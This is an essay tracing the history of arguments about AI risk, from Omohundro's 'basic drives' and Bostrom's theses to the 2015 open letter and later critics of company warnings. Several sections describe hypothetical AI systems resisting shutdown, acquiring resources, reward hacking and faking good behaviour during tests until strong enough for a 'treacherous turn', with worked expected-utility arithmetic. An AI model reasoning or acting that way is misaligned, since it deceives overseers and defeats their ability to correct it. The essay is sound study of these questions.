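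The next drive, toward rationality, depends on the argument about waste. A system that expects to be rewritten many times has a reason to work out exactly what its goals are and record them, so that later versions pursue the same ones.

It also has a reason to keep those goals, because it judges a proposed change by the utility function it has now. If an agent that loves books were altered to enjoy burning them, it would go on to destroy what it now cares about. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might have a peculiar utility function that refers to its own contents. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, suggested the third exception, that a system might give itself a taste for revenge and show others that it had done so, to deter attacks.

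Omohundro next argues that the system must protect its way of measuring success. His answer to wireheading, which uses a counter of chess wins as the example, is much the same as Yudkowsky's in 2001 and has the same limitation.

Self-protection is the easiest to argue for, because a robot that is switched off can't win games. But this argument applies only if the robot's model of the world includes itself and the off switch, and if its utility function counts future games.

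The last drives are toward acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with nearly any goal, and the system's calculations include no penalty for hurting the present owners of these resources unless somebody adds one. Most of these resources are in outer space, so a robot that plans far enough ahead would benefit from a spaceship. In the 2007 version, Omohundro also listed a drive toward creativity, which he hoped might produce music, love and poetry.

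Omohundro called these tendencies drives because a system follows them unless its goals give it a reason not to. Counterexamples are easy to find, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. So he was describing a default that careful designers could override, though doing so would have some drawbacks.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extended the chess robot example to answer roboticists who tell nervous visitors, "We can always unplug it!" He argued that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it acquires a reason to stop him permanently, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. He leaves out that this holds only if the robot is powerful enough to get away with it. In a town with police, killing its owner would probably interfere with its goal of playing chess. As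 remedies, he proposed cooperative goals and a legal system for machines like the one that restrains human sociopaths.

### Two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated two claims that earlier writers had usually run together.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that, with some small exceptions, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a very simple system cannot hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

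Bostrom's thesis challenges the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and then do it. Yudkowsky had held a version of this view in the 1990s. Bostrom first cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral truths do motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty grasps those truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around his preferences, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

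The orthogonality thesis, like Yudkowsky's counting argument, concerns only what is possible, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that machines will have random goals. Bostrom separately claims that a machine that counts grains of sand would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That claim was plausible when he imagined programmers writing goals by hand.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims would help an agent reach its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom credited the idea to Omohundro but disliked the word "drive", since most people with an income have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody has a drive to do so.

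Bostrom lists five such aims, with qualifications that popular accounts often omit. An agent has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends into the future. It also has a reason to preserve its goals, and for software that can copy itself this may matter more than the survival of any one copy. It would often gain from becoming more intelligent, but not always, because intelligence has drawbacks. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock. The last two aims are better technology and more resources. The case for acquiring resources without limit is strongest for a superintelligence without rivals, and he admits that competition among several would complicate matters in ways nobody yet understood.

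One natural remedy is to give the machine a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom explains in a footnote how this could fail. After making 32, the machine still can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly, and each further check raises its confidence slightly. If it has no other use for matter and energy, it will keep acquiring them to continue checking. Even a small penalty for using resources would stop this particular machine, but its designers would have to think of adding one.

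### Why a bad system might pass its tests

Simple arithmetic shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose engineers build a system whose utility is the number of paperclips it ever makes, and suppose it can predict what people will do to it. (All the numbers that follow are invented.) They plan to switch it off tonight, by which time it will have made a million. If it stayed on, it would make a trillion. Let $p$ be its chance of preventing the shutdown if it tries:

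$$EU(\text{comply}) = 10^6$$

$$EU(\text{resist}) = p \times 10^{12} + (1-p) \times 10^6$$

Resisting scores higher for any $p$ above zero, even if the system has no fear of death. If a failed attempt also loses half the day's production, a one-in-two-million chance of success is enough to break even.

Now suppose the engineers test the system for a month before they let it control anything, and will scrap it if it misbehaves. The system is weak, so an attempt to escape during the test has a one in a thousand chance of success. If it behaves well, it has a 90 percent chance of passing and then, with factories under its control, a 50 percent chance of getting its way. If we ignore the clips it makes in the meantime, trying now yields an expected one billion clips and waiting yields 450 billion, so its best plan is to behave perfectly during the test.

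A system that really shares the engineers' aims would also behave perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is bad after it passes equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}$$

If both kinds almost always pass, the ratio is close to one, so the engineers have learned almost nothing about which kind they have. The test is still useful for catching clumsy systems, but those are less dangerous.

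In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the treacherous turn. He imagined years in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, so that everyone reasonably concludes that greater intelligence makes AI safer, and then a point at which this stops being true. Bostrom also sorted the ways a superintelligence could fail disastrously. A summary that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published that August lists three. "Perverse instantiation" is achieving a harmless-sounding goal in a way its programmers would hate, "infrastructure profusion" is the paperclip kind of disaster, and "mind crime" is the mistreatment of conscious minds simulated inside the machine.

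The idea that a machine would fake good behaviour is older than Bostrom's phrase for it. In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers to assume that a hostile system could hide its intentions. In the institute's 2010 summary, he and his colleagues added a motive, writing that unsafe systems "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", because they couldn't pursue their goals if people destroyed them. The circulating copy cites a web page accessed in May 2012, so the wording may be slightly later than 2010. An older statement of the complete idea could well exist on the mailing lists.

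At the end of his 2012 paper, Bostrom suggested that a machine that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and take "a sinister turn" when cooperation no longer did. The machine needn't pretend anything, and it might not even have planned to turn.

The arithmetic depends on assumptions that could easily fail. The system must at least suspect that it is being tested. It must care about clips made after the test, because a system that counts only today's clips gains nothing by waiting. It must also expect to keep its goal until it is strong. If the engineers are going to retrain it next week to pursue a different goal, waiting helps the retrained system's goal rather than its own, unless good behaviour would persuade them not to retrain it. The engineers can also deceive the system by staging a convincing chance to escape and seeing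 whether it takes it, but this works only if the system can't tell the staged chance from a real one.

### Does the argument need a fixed goal?

In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), Responsible Intelligent Systems objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. Deep Blue represented only the chess game, so it could not consider any action that would keep it switched on, and improving its chess by the same methods would not have changed that. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, plans in the physical world and represents itself as part of that world. He said his conclusions covered almost every sufficiently powerful system, including the ones his audience in Memphis was building, but "sufficiently powerful" has to include abilities like these as well as skill.

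The theorem about expected utility doesn't establish that a machine will have these drives, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. A machine that twitches at random perfectly maximises a function that awards one point for exactly those twitches, but nobody would predict from this that it will seek resources. The drives follow only if the utility function concerns how the world turns out over some stretch of time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought the existing arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give them formal models. Such models can show what follows for an agent that values outcomes, but not whether a given piece of software is such an agent.

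The argument applies to a system that chooses its actions for their effects some way ahead and keeps its aims long enough for those effects to matter. The system doesn't need a single, fixed goal. Most people still avoid death and would like more money, even though they have many goals that shift over the years. A system with mixed and changeable aims would have weaker versions of the same tendencies, and some of its other aims might restrain them, as other aims do in most people.

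No one writes down a utility function for a language model, and Omohundro's drives would hardly apply to a model that only continued text. But companies train these models further to complete long tasks, which requires a system to keep pursuing an aim and deal with obstacles. Omohundro's 2008 argument therefore implies that the more an AI system plans toward lasting aims, the more it will tend to resist interference with them. Experiments have to test whether real systems do this.

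### Caplan's answers

In March 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four statements he denied, and Caplan responded to each on the blog EconLog.

He accepted the core of the first, orthogonality, agreeing that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge. He replied only "Agree" to a version of instrumental convergence in which a paperclip maximiser also hides its thoughts from its programmers until it is nearly sure of victory.

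The third statement was that AI might gain capability very fast or end up very far ahead of people. Caplan disagreed "at least in spirit". He thought Hanson had won the 2008 debate, and he said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away. He also complained that every scenario has some "possibility", and asked for a probability with a time frame.

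He rejected the last statement, that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. He said that no creature or group is automatically nice, including humanity, so the fact that AIs aren't either was a flimsy reason to worry. He thought the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such systems on purpose. Since human error and passion had also brought nuclear dangers, a larger role for AIs made him a little less worried.

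Yudkowsky conceded the complaint about "possibility". He said nobody had good knowledge of the year, though judging by his own behaviour he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AI could pass an unrestricted hour-long Turing test, in which a judge may probe any human ability that conversation can reveal. He then asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser cleverer than people would be harmless, that it would never become much cleverer, or that only a government would make one. Caplan didn't answer in the thread.

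One blog commenter, John, noticed that Caplan's quick agreement to the second statement undercut his answer to the last, because a paperclip maximiser can be dangerous without anyone making it so on purpose. Another, roystgnr, wrote that every large program has bugs, and that he always started repairing serious ones by switching the machine off and restoring a backup, which can't be done for the universe. James of Seattle asked why everyone imagined a single machine, when a society of AIs might police its own members. Mark Bahner replied that humans have no Interpol for squirrels. A sceptic, mjgeddes, gave each of the four statements even odds, multiplied them to get about 6 percent, and concluded that we probably had nothing to worry about. But multiplying the odds this way is wrong because the statements aren't independent, and even a 6 percent chance of the end of the world would be very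 worrying.

Caplan had found a real gap. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a dangerous goal to be reasonably likely, and orthogonality establishes only that one is possible. But since Caplan had agreed to instrumental convergence, his lack of worry about accidents must depend on his answer to the third statement, that AI will not quickly become vastly more capable than people. That was a forecast about technology, and neither economists nor Yudkowsky had special knowledge of it in 2016.

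### The version of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now leads the institute, restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, still says that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal, and that its intermediate goals are easier to predict. It compares them to petrol stations, where almost every driver has to stop whatever the destination. In this account the danger is still indifference rather than malice, and Omohundro's audience in 2007 would have recognised all of these points.

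Omohundro and Bostrom, however, reasoned about a machine with an explicit utility function, and Bostrom hoped programmers would write a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies now make AI, by adjusting enormous numbers of parameters until the system performs well. Engineers grow such a system more than they design it, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can end up with goals its makers did not choose and cannot predict. This partly answers Caplan's complaint, because it gives a reason to expect wrong goals by default, whereas orthogonality only allowed for them. This part of the case draws most on recent AI, though Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard in 2006 that a trained network learns what its examples teach, not what its trainers meant.

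In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might be possible to guarantee what a machine was trying to do, even if nobody could guarantee that it would succeed. They wrote that an inspector can't prove that Deep Blue will beat Garry Kasparov, but might find from its code that it searches for winning positions. Nobody can yet read the goals of a large language model from its parameters in that way.

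The advice has also reversed. The 2010 summary proposed developing friendly AI and said a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, given the technology's benefits and the competition for it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares asked governments to agree on such a treaty and stop development.

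## Scientists and public figures who joined before language models

In 2008, the year Omohundro published his paper on the chess robot, the main professional society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to look into such worries. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, nearly all of them computer scientists, including Sebastian Thrun, who later developed Google's driverless car, and Andrew Ng, then at Stanford. The panel's brief included responding to the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and it named Good and Vinge as sources of the idea.

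Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and to turn attention to nearer problems such as privacy and malware that learns. But it favoured more research on verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

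The interim report contains no argument for the scepticism. Horvitz and Selman attribute the concern to lay people, science fiction writers and futurists. They don't mention Omohundro or Yudkowsky, who had both already published reasons why a machine with an ordinary goal might resist control. The panel may have discussed those reasons and found them weak, or may never have come across them. Slow progress in AI was a simpler reason for its members to be calm. The two chairs wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

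The leading AI researchers on this panel knew about the concern over misaligned AI 13 years before ChatGPT, and on the whole they rejected it. Their response is evidence against the claim that experts have been warning about it for decades.

### Russell's question

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is best known for the standard AI textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig of Google. He told Quanta Magazine in 2015 (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*) that the first edition, from 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about that very much. His slides for a January 2015 talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, reproduce some of the old text. It mentions futurists who thought humanity's survival might matter less once we had created higher intelligences,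 and then adds "Something to think about, anyway." Russell was raising a question in 1994 but had no theory of what would go wrong.

TIME dates Stuart Russell's preoccupation with the question to about 2013. In August of that year he chaired a panel on it in Beijing at IJCAI, a leading international AI conference. His slides for the panel, *The Future of AI*, quote Good on the last invention that people need ever make and call success in AI the biggest event in human history. The next slide adds that it might also be the last event.

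Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath and one of the speakers, wrote up the discussion the same month in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). She remembered an argument over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. When an optimist on the panel said that only some groups of people get wiped out, never everyone, she answered, "Groups are getting bigger." Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as the scientists working on biological weapons had done, and to do better than the physicists. Thrun was extremely optimistic. The hall was full, although the panel took place on a Friday afternoon after the last contributed talks and the speakers had wondered whether everyone would go sightseeing.

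The general public heard the argument in spring 2014, in an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* gives the full text, which starts from the film *Transcendence*. The four argue that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain, and that Good's intelligence explosion is possible. They write that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compare humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they'll leave the lights on.

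They don't explain why a machine would be hard to control, so someone who read only this article would learn about Good's intelligence explosion but nothing about misaligned goals. They also complain that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes does serious research on the subject, and name four of these institutes. Moss (2014) notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and that Tegmark had just co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. None of this brought them much money, but the article was partly an appeal on behalf of their own organisations.

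Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that July. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates later praised it too. But David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had entered the field to take part in the rise of deep learning, writes in a 2026 memoir that AI researchers widely criticised the book, often dismissing it as "philosophy", and that none of the critiques were very good. Krueger thinks Russell was harder for them to dismiss because he was not a philosopher, so people around Krueger wrote him off as a relic of an older kind of AI.

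Krueger campaigns about misaligned AI and was writing more than ten years later, so his memory needs checking. He had already corrected one error himself, having implied in an earlier instalment that Russell spoke up only after Bostrom's book. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's group at Oxford, dates the Beijing panel to 9 August 2013, eleven months before the book, which supports the correction. Krueger also says that most AI researchers didn't want to hear about the concern. Bryson's full hall suggests that many did, though they may not have been persuaded.

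### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with outsiders worried about AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, helped pay for the meeting. The organisers listed in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) included Russell, Norvig, both chairs of the 2009 panel and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. The group photograph shows Yudkowsky, Hibbard, Hanson and Vinge alongside Google's general counsel and Ilya Sutskever, one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest.

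In his talk, Russell gave the argument that had been missing from the newspaper article. He said that nobody has to assume spontaneous malevolence, only "competent decision making". His main point was instrumental convergence, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had described it. He added that if designers leave something people care about out of a machine's objective, the plan that best meets the objective will often push that thing to an extreme. This time the argument came from a mainstream AI professor, and the audience included the president of AAAI.

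A week later the institute released an open letter that Russell had drafted. The letter had over 70 signatories on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more followed. The names in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include at least eight of the 25 members of the AAAI panel, with both chairs among them. They also include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning.

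The letter calls for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and states that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, so the many signatures aren't evidence that researchers had come to fear either. Someone who only wanted driverless cars to be safe could have signed it. The letter presents the AAAI panel as a forerunner but doesn't mention that the panel had thought large-scale loss of control unlikely. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, which is consistent with Krueger's recollection that they played down the danger in these years. Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds in 2023. Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel who also signed, published an article in 2016 denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

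The document attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), was more explicit. It sorts part of the work by the questions an engineer would ask, which are whether the system was built right, whether it was the right system to build, and whether it can still be fixed if it was built wrong. The first two correspond roughly to the technical and philosophical failures Yudkowsky described in 2006, and the last to his fear that nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

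Musk, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, gave the institute 10 million dollars for research grants. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". An outsider could reasonably rely on the letter, but this means his gift is not independent evidence of danger, and the letter was vague enough for sceptics to sign. About 300 research groups had applied for grants by the end of March, and in July Fortune (2015) reported that 37 of them would share 7 million dollars. The grants gave academics a modest financial reason to take an interest in AI safety, which they had lacked before. Musk also helped to found OpenAI that December.

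### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Researchers with grants still needed specific problems to work on, and "make superintelligence friendly" was too broad a task for a doctoral student with a few computers. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google and later the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five colleagues. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico as graduate students. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and most of its examples concern a robot that cleans offices. The six thought they could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, which they thought tended to make the discussion speculative.

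Amodei and his colleagues called their first problem negative side effects. If engineers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid the vase in its path. This is a version of the machine that dismantles the solar system to prove a theorem, made small enough to test. They suggested penalising a robot for how much it changes its surroundings, which is similar to the crude check on grams of matter that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. It is difficult to define "change" so that the robot neither breaks the vase nor stops other people from moving it.

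Reward hacking is the old worry about wireheading. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could shut its eyes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get a higher numerical score. Engineers train it on the score itself, so Yudkowsky and Omohundro's earlier answer offers little reassurance.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when people can't check everything it does. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owner won't stand beside it all day, so it has to learn the difference from occasional corrections. Wiener had worried in 1960 about operators too slow to follow their machines. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some errors can't be undone. A robot may try out ways of mopping, but it must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last problem, distributional shift,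 occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from and carries on with unjustified confidence. A robot trained in offices might be dangerous on a factory floor, for much the same reason that the army's network in Yudkowsky's story took sunshine as a sign that there were no tanks.

The list doesn't include a machine that resists being switched off or behaves well only while it is weak. Russell's group took up the off switch in a separate paper later that year, *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is $U$, and it isn't sure what $U$ is. If it acts at once, it can expect $E[U]$. If it switches itself off, the result is zero. If it waits, an owner who knows her own mind will let it go ahead when $U$ is positive and switch it off when $U$ is negative, and waiting is never worse:

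$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

As an invented example, suppose the robot gives a 70 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30 percent chance that it is worth minus 20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because she would stop a harmful action, so the robot does better if she can still switch it off. Bostrom's paperclip machine resists being switched off because it is certain about its goal. *Provably beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) therefore proposes building systems that are explicitly uncertain about what people want. But if the owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake, a robot that is nearly sure of $U$ does better by ignoring her, and a robot that keeps learning about her will become more sure.

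Work like this made the subject respectable because researchers could do it without believing that AI would ever threaten anyone's life. For the same reason, its acceptance is weak evidence of how many researchers shared the larger concern. Krueger remembers telling strangers at conferences around 2016 that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone. They said that was cool and told him about their own work on computer vision. In March 2017, Russell was still writing that some in mainstream AI dismissed the long-term worries.

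### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this dismissal. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a pressing problem one day, he said, with people dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco a year later.

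Ng saw no path from the software his company was shipping to software that turns evil. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that the best translation systems had trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he worried more about AI's effect on jobs.

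The evidence from translation shows that people learn from fewer examples than machines do, but it doesn't rule out a machine catching up with enough examples and computing power. "Turning evil" was never the claim, as Russell had told his audience in Puerto Rico the month before. But Ng's main point doesn't depend on that phrase. If the technology is centuries off, working on its safety now probably is a waste of time, however it might cause harm.

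Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, made a similar case in a November 2014 blog post. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. He argued that people worried because they mistook real recent advances in one part of AI for progress on the much larger task of building a machine with a will of its own. If Krueger means to include Brooks among the critics, he is unfair to them, because Brooks had identified the step in the argument for concern that depended most on guesswork.

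The other side didn't claim that the danger was close. Russell listed "It's right around the corner" among the misconceptions about superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), then CSER's executive director, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that human-level AI was at least decades and possibly centuries away. Most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico guessed that it would come before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*, but people who attend a conference on the subject aren't a representative sample. The two sides disagreed about what to do when nobody knows the date. Russell noted in his slides that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This one example doesn't show that AI will arrive early, but it is a fair reply to anyone who confidently says "hundreds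 of years". Russell later answered the Mars comparison by extending it. He said that the AI industry was already planning to move everyone to Mars and hadn't considered what we would breathe there.

Another complaint was that the topic took attention from harm AI was already doing. The 2009 panel had made a similar complaint about futurists. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made the point more sharply in the New York Times in June 2016, under the headline "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She cited Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas, and a program American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, which wrongly flagged black defendants about twice as often as white defendants. Crawford suggested that rich white men might fear an artificial apex predator because they had so little else to fear from the technology.

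Krueger calls this zero-sum thinking and traces the lasting rift between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to it. Crawford was right that newspapers have limited space and that Musk took up a lot of it. But the two sets of problems overlapped in research. A photo program that fails badly on people who are rare in its training data is an example of distributional shift, or something close to it. The letter had also called for work on law and economics as well as on control.

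Self-interest doesn't explain these people's positions well. Ng and DeepMind's founders all worked for companies that sold AI, but Ng told people not to worry and the founders signed the letter.

### Deep learning or the old argument?

Edesess thinks that concern about AI came from chatbots. A critic could say the same of deep learning in 2015, and would be largely right about many of the AI researchers who joined then. Selman said as much in Puerto Rico. In his slides for a session there, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". For fifty years, people had written programs that could reason and plan but relied on something else to supply a description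 of their surroundings. Thrun's robot car drove "blind" in 2005. Now that programs could begin to see and hear, all the older methods might suddenly become useful in the real world. Selman adds that hardly anyone had predicted the success of neural networks, and that many researchers had given up on them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also began with deep learning when discussing why the letter had come when it did. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), refers to "rapid progress in AI".

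Other people's reasons were older or had little to do with neural networks. Russell had raised the question in his textbook 18 years before the ImageNet result. In his Beijing slides, he says that progress is accelerating but doesn't mention deep learning, which appears only in the 2015 talk, as one advance among several. The article with Hawking lists self-driving cars, a computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and digital assistants such as Siri as recent landmarks. Its case for an eventual intelligence explosion comes from physics and Good. Bostrom's book grew out of papers he had been publishing since 2002, and Musk cited the researchers.

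They all took the idea of the danger from Good, Omohundro and Bostrom rather than from deep learning, which changed their estimate of when it might matter. Signs that a technology is coming are relevant evidence about a risk that depends on it, though Brooks may have been right that people read too much into these signs. A handful of people around Tallinn, Tegmark and Russell wrote the newspaper article, organised the conference and drafted the letter. Without them, the same change of mood might not have produced a letter to sign.

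Language models played no part in it. After listing recent successes, Selman named some things that nobody yet knew how to do. One was getting a machine to understand the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person sees at once that "it" means the table, but in January 2015 no program could reliably work that out.

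## Company leaders' warnings before and after they had products to sell

Several of the people who were worried about AI in January 2015 now compete to build it. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI that December with Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk later started a rival, xAI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind leads Google's AI research. Some company leaders still say that their technology could lead to catastrophe. Their critics say that AI companies give such warnings because it makes their products look powerful or serves their other interests (the marketing charge).

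### Why a company might want to sound dangerous

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in May 2026 that the warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). A chief executive who says his software might wipe out humanity is also telling customers, without having to prove it, that the software is extraordinarily capable.

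OpenAI's account of a GPT-4 test supports her. In March 2023 the company published a system card for the model, a document describing its training, tests and failures. It describes how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the card leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, which make the model look much less independent. Companies publish such cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that OpenAI made its product sound scarier than it was because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". An outside research group ran the test, so OpenAI's marketing staff can't have staged it, but OpenAI chose what to include in the card.

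In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on AI systems that might come to improve themselves beyond human control. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls such warnings from AI companies "doom trolling". His reply, *Dear AI Companies*, compares the report to a slick paper from Ford warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and regretting that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport argues that if the companies believe what they say, they must stop at once and use everything they have to stop the other laboratories too, and that otherwise they are using the anxiety of millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

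But people do keep making things they believe are harmful. One reader replied on Newport's blog that oil companies in the 1970s knew the risks of their product and kept selling it. Another pointed out that the companies also hid what they knew, which limits the comparison. A developer might also accept Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that careful people should build AI before careless people do. That argument is very convenient for the head of an AI company, though in 2001 it was convenient mainly for Yudkowsky's own small charity.

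Newport answers this in a PBS television interview, *Doom Trolling* (2026). He says no accepted principle of product safety lets a company release something harmful because another country is releasing it too. He may well be right, but he is objecting to what the companies do, and his objection doesn't show that they disbelieve their own warnings.

In the same interview he lists possible motives for the warnings. Frightening talk makes a technology seem important, so investors care less about present revenue. It helps companies recruit engineers in San Francisco, many of whom already think this way. It may also bring in regulations that large companies can meet and their competitors can't. But he gives more weight to Silicon Valley culture. Although he coined the term "doom trolling", he thinks many of the people it describes believe what they say. He calls the belief "quasi-religious" for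 many people in Silicon Valley and doubts that the companies are playing a "grand game of 4D chess".

He also says that around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public, industry leaders took back their predictions that AI would eliminate huge numbers of office jobs, and the companies emphasized superintelligence more. If he has the order right, commercial pressure does affect which dangers executives mention. But if frightening predictions help companies sell, it's odd that executives would take one back just before a share sale.

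### Distraction and regulation

Bender also complains that talk of extinction hides the harm AI is doing now. She and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, make this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They call the companies' research reports pseudoscience that misdirects regulators toward imaginary scenarios. They also compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives stock answers to any question. Attention to extinction is a distraction only if the danger isn't real, so their charge depends a good deal on that comparison, which has fitted later models less and less well.

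The charge also implies that interest in present harms should fall when interest in extinction rises. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his own heart is mostly with the safety side, looked for evidence of this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He explains that if the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, more for one problem means less for the others, but alarm about one problem may also draw people to the whole subject. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after that spring's extinction warnings. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about the larger risks showed more support for dealing with the present ones. Other events in 2023 could explain the first result, and neither study reveals companies' motives,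 since a company might try to distract people and fail.

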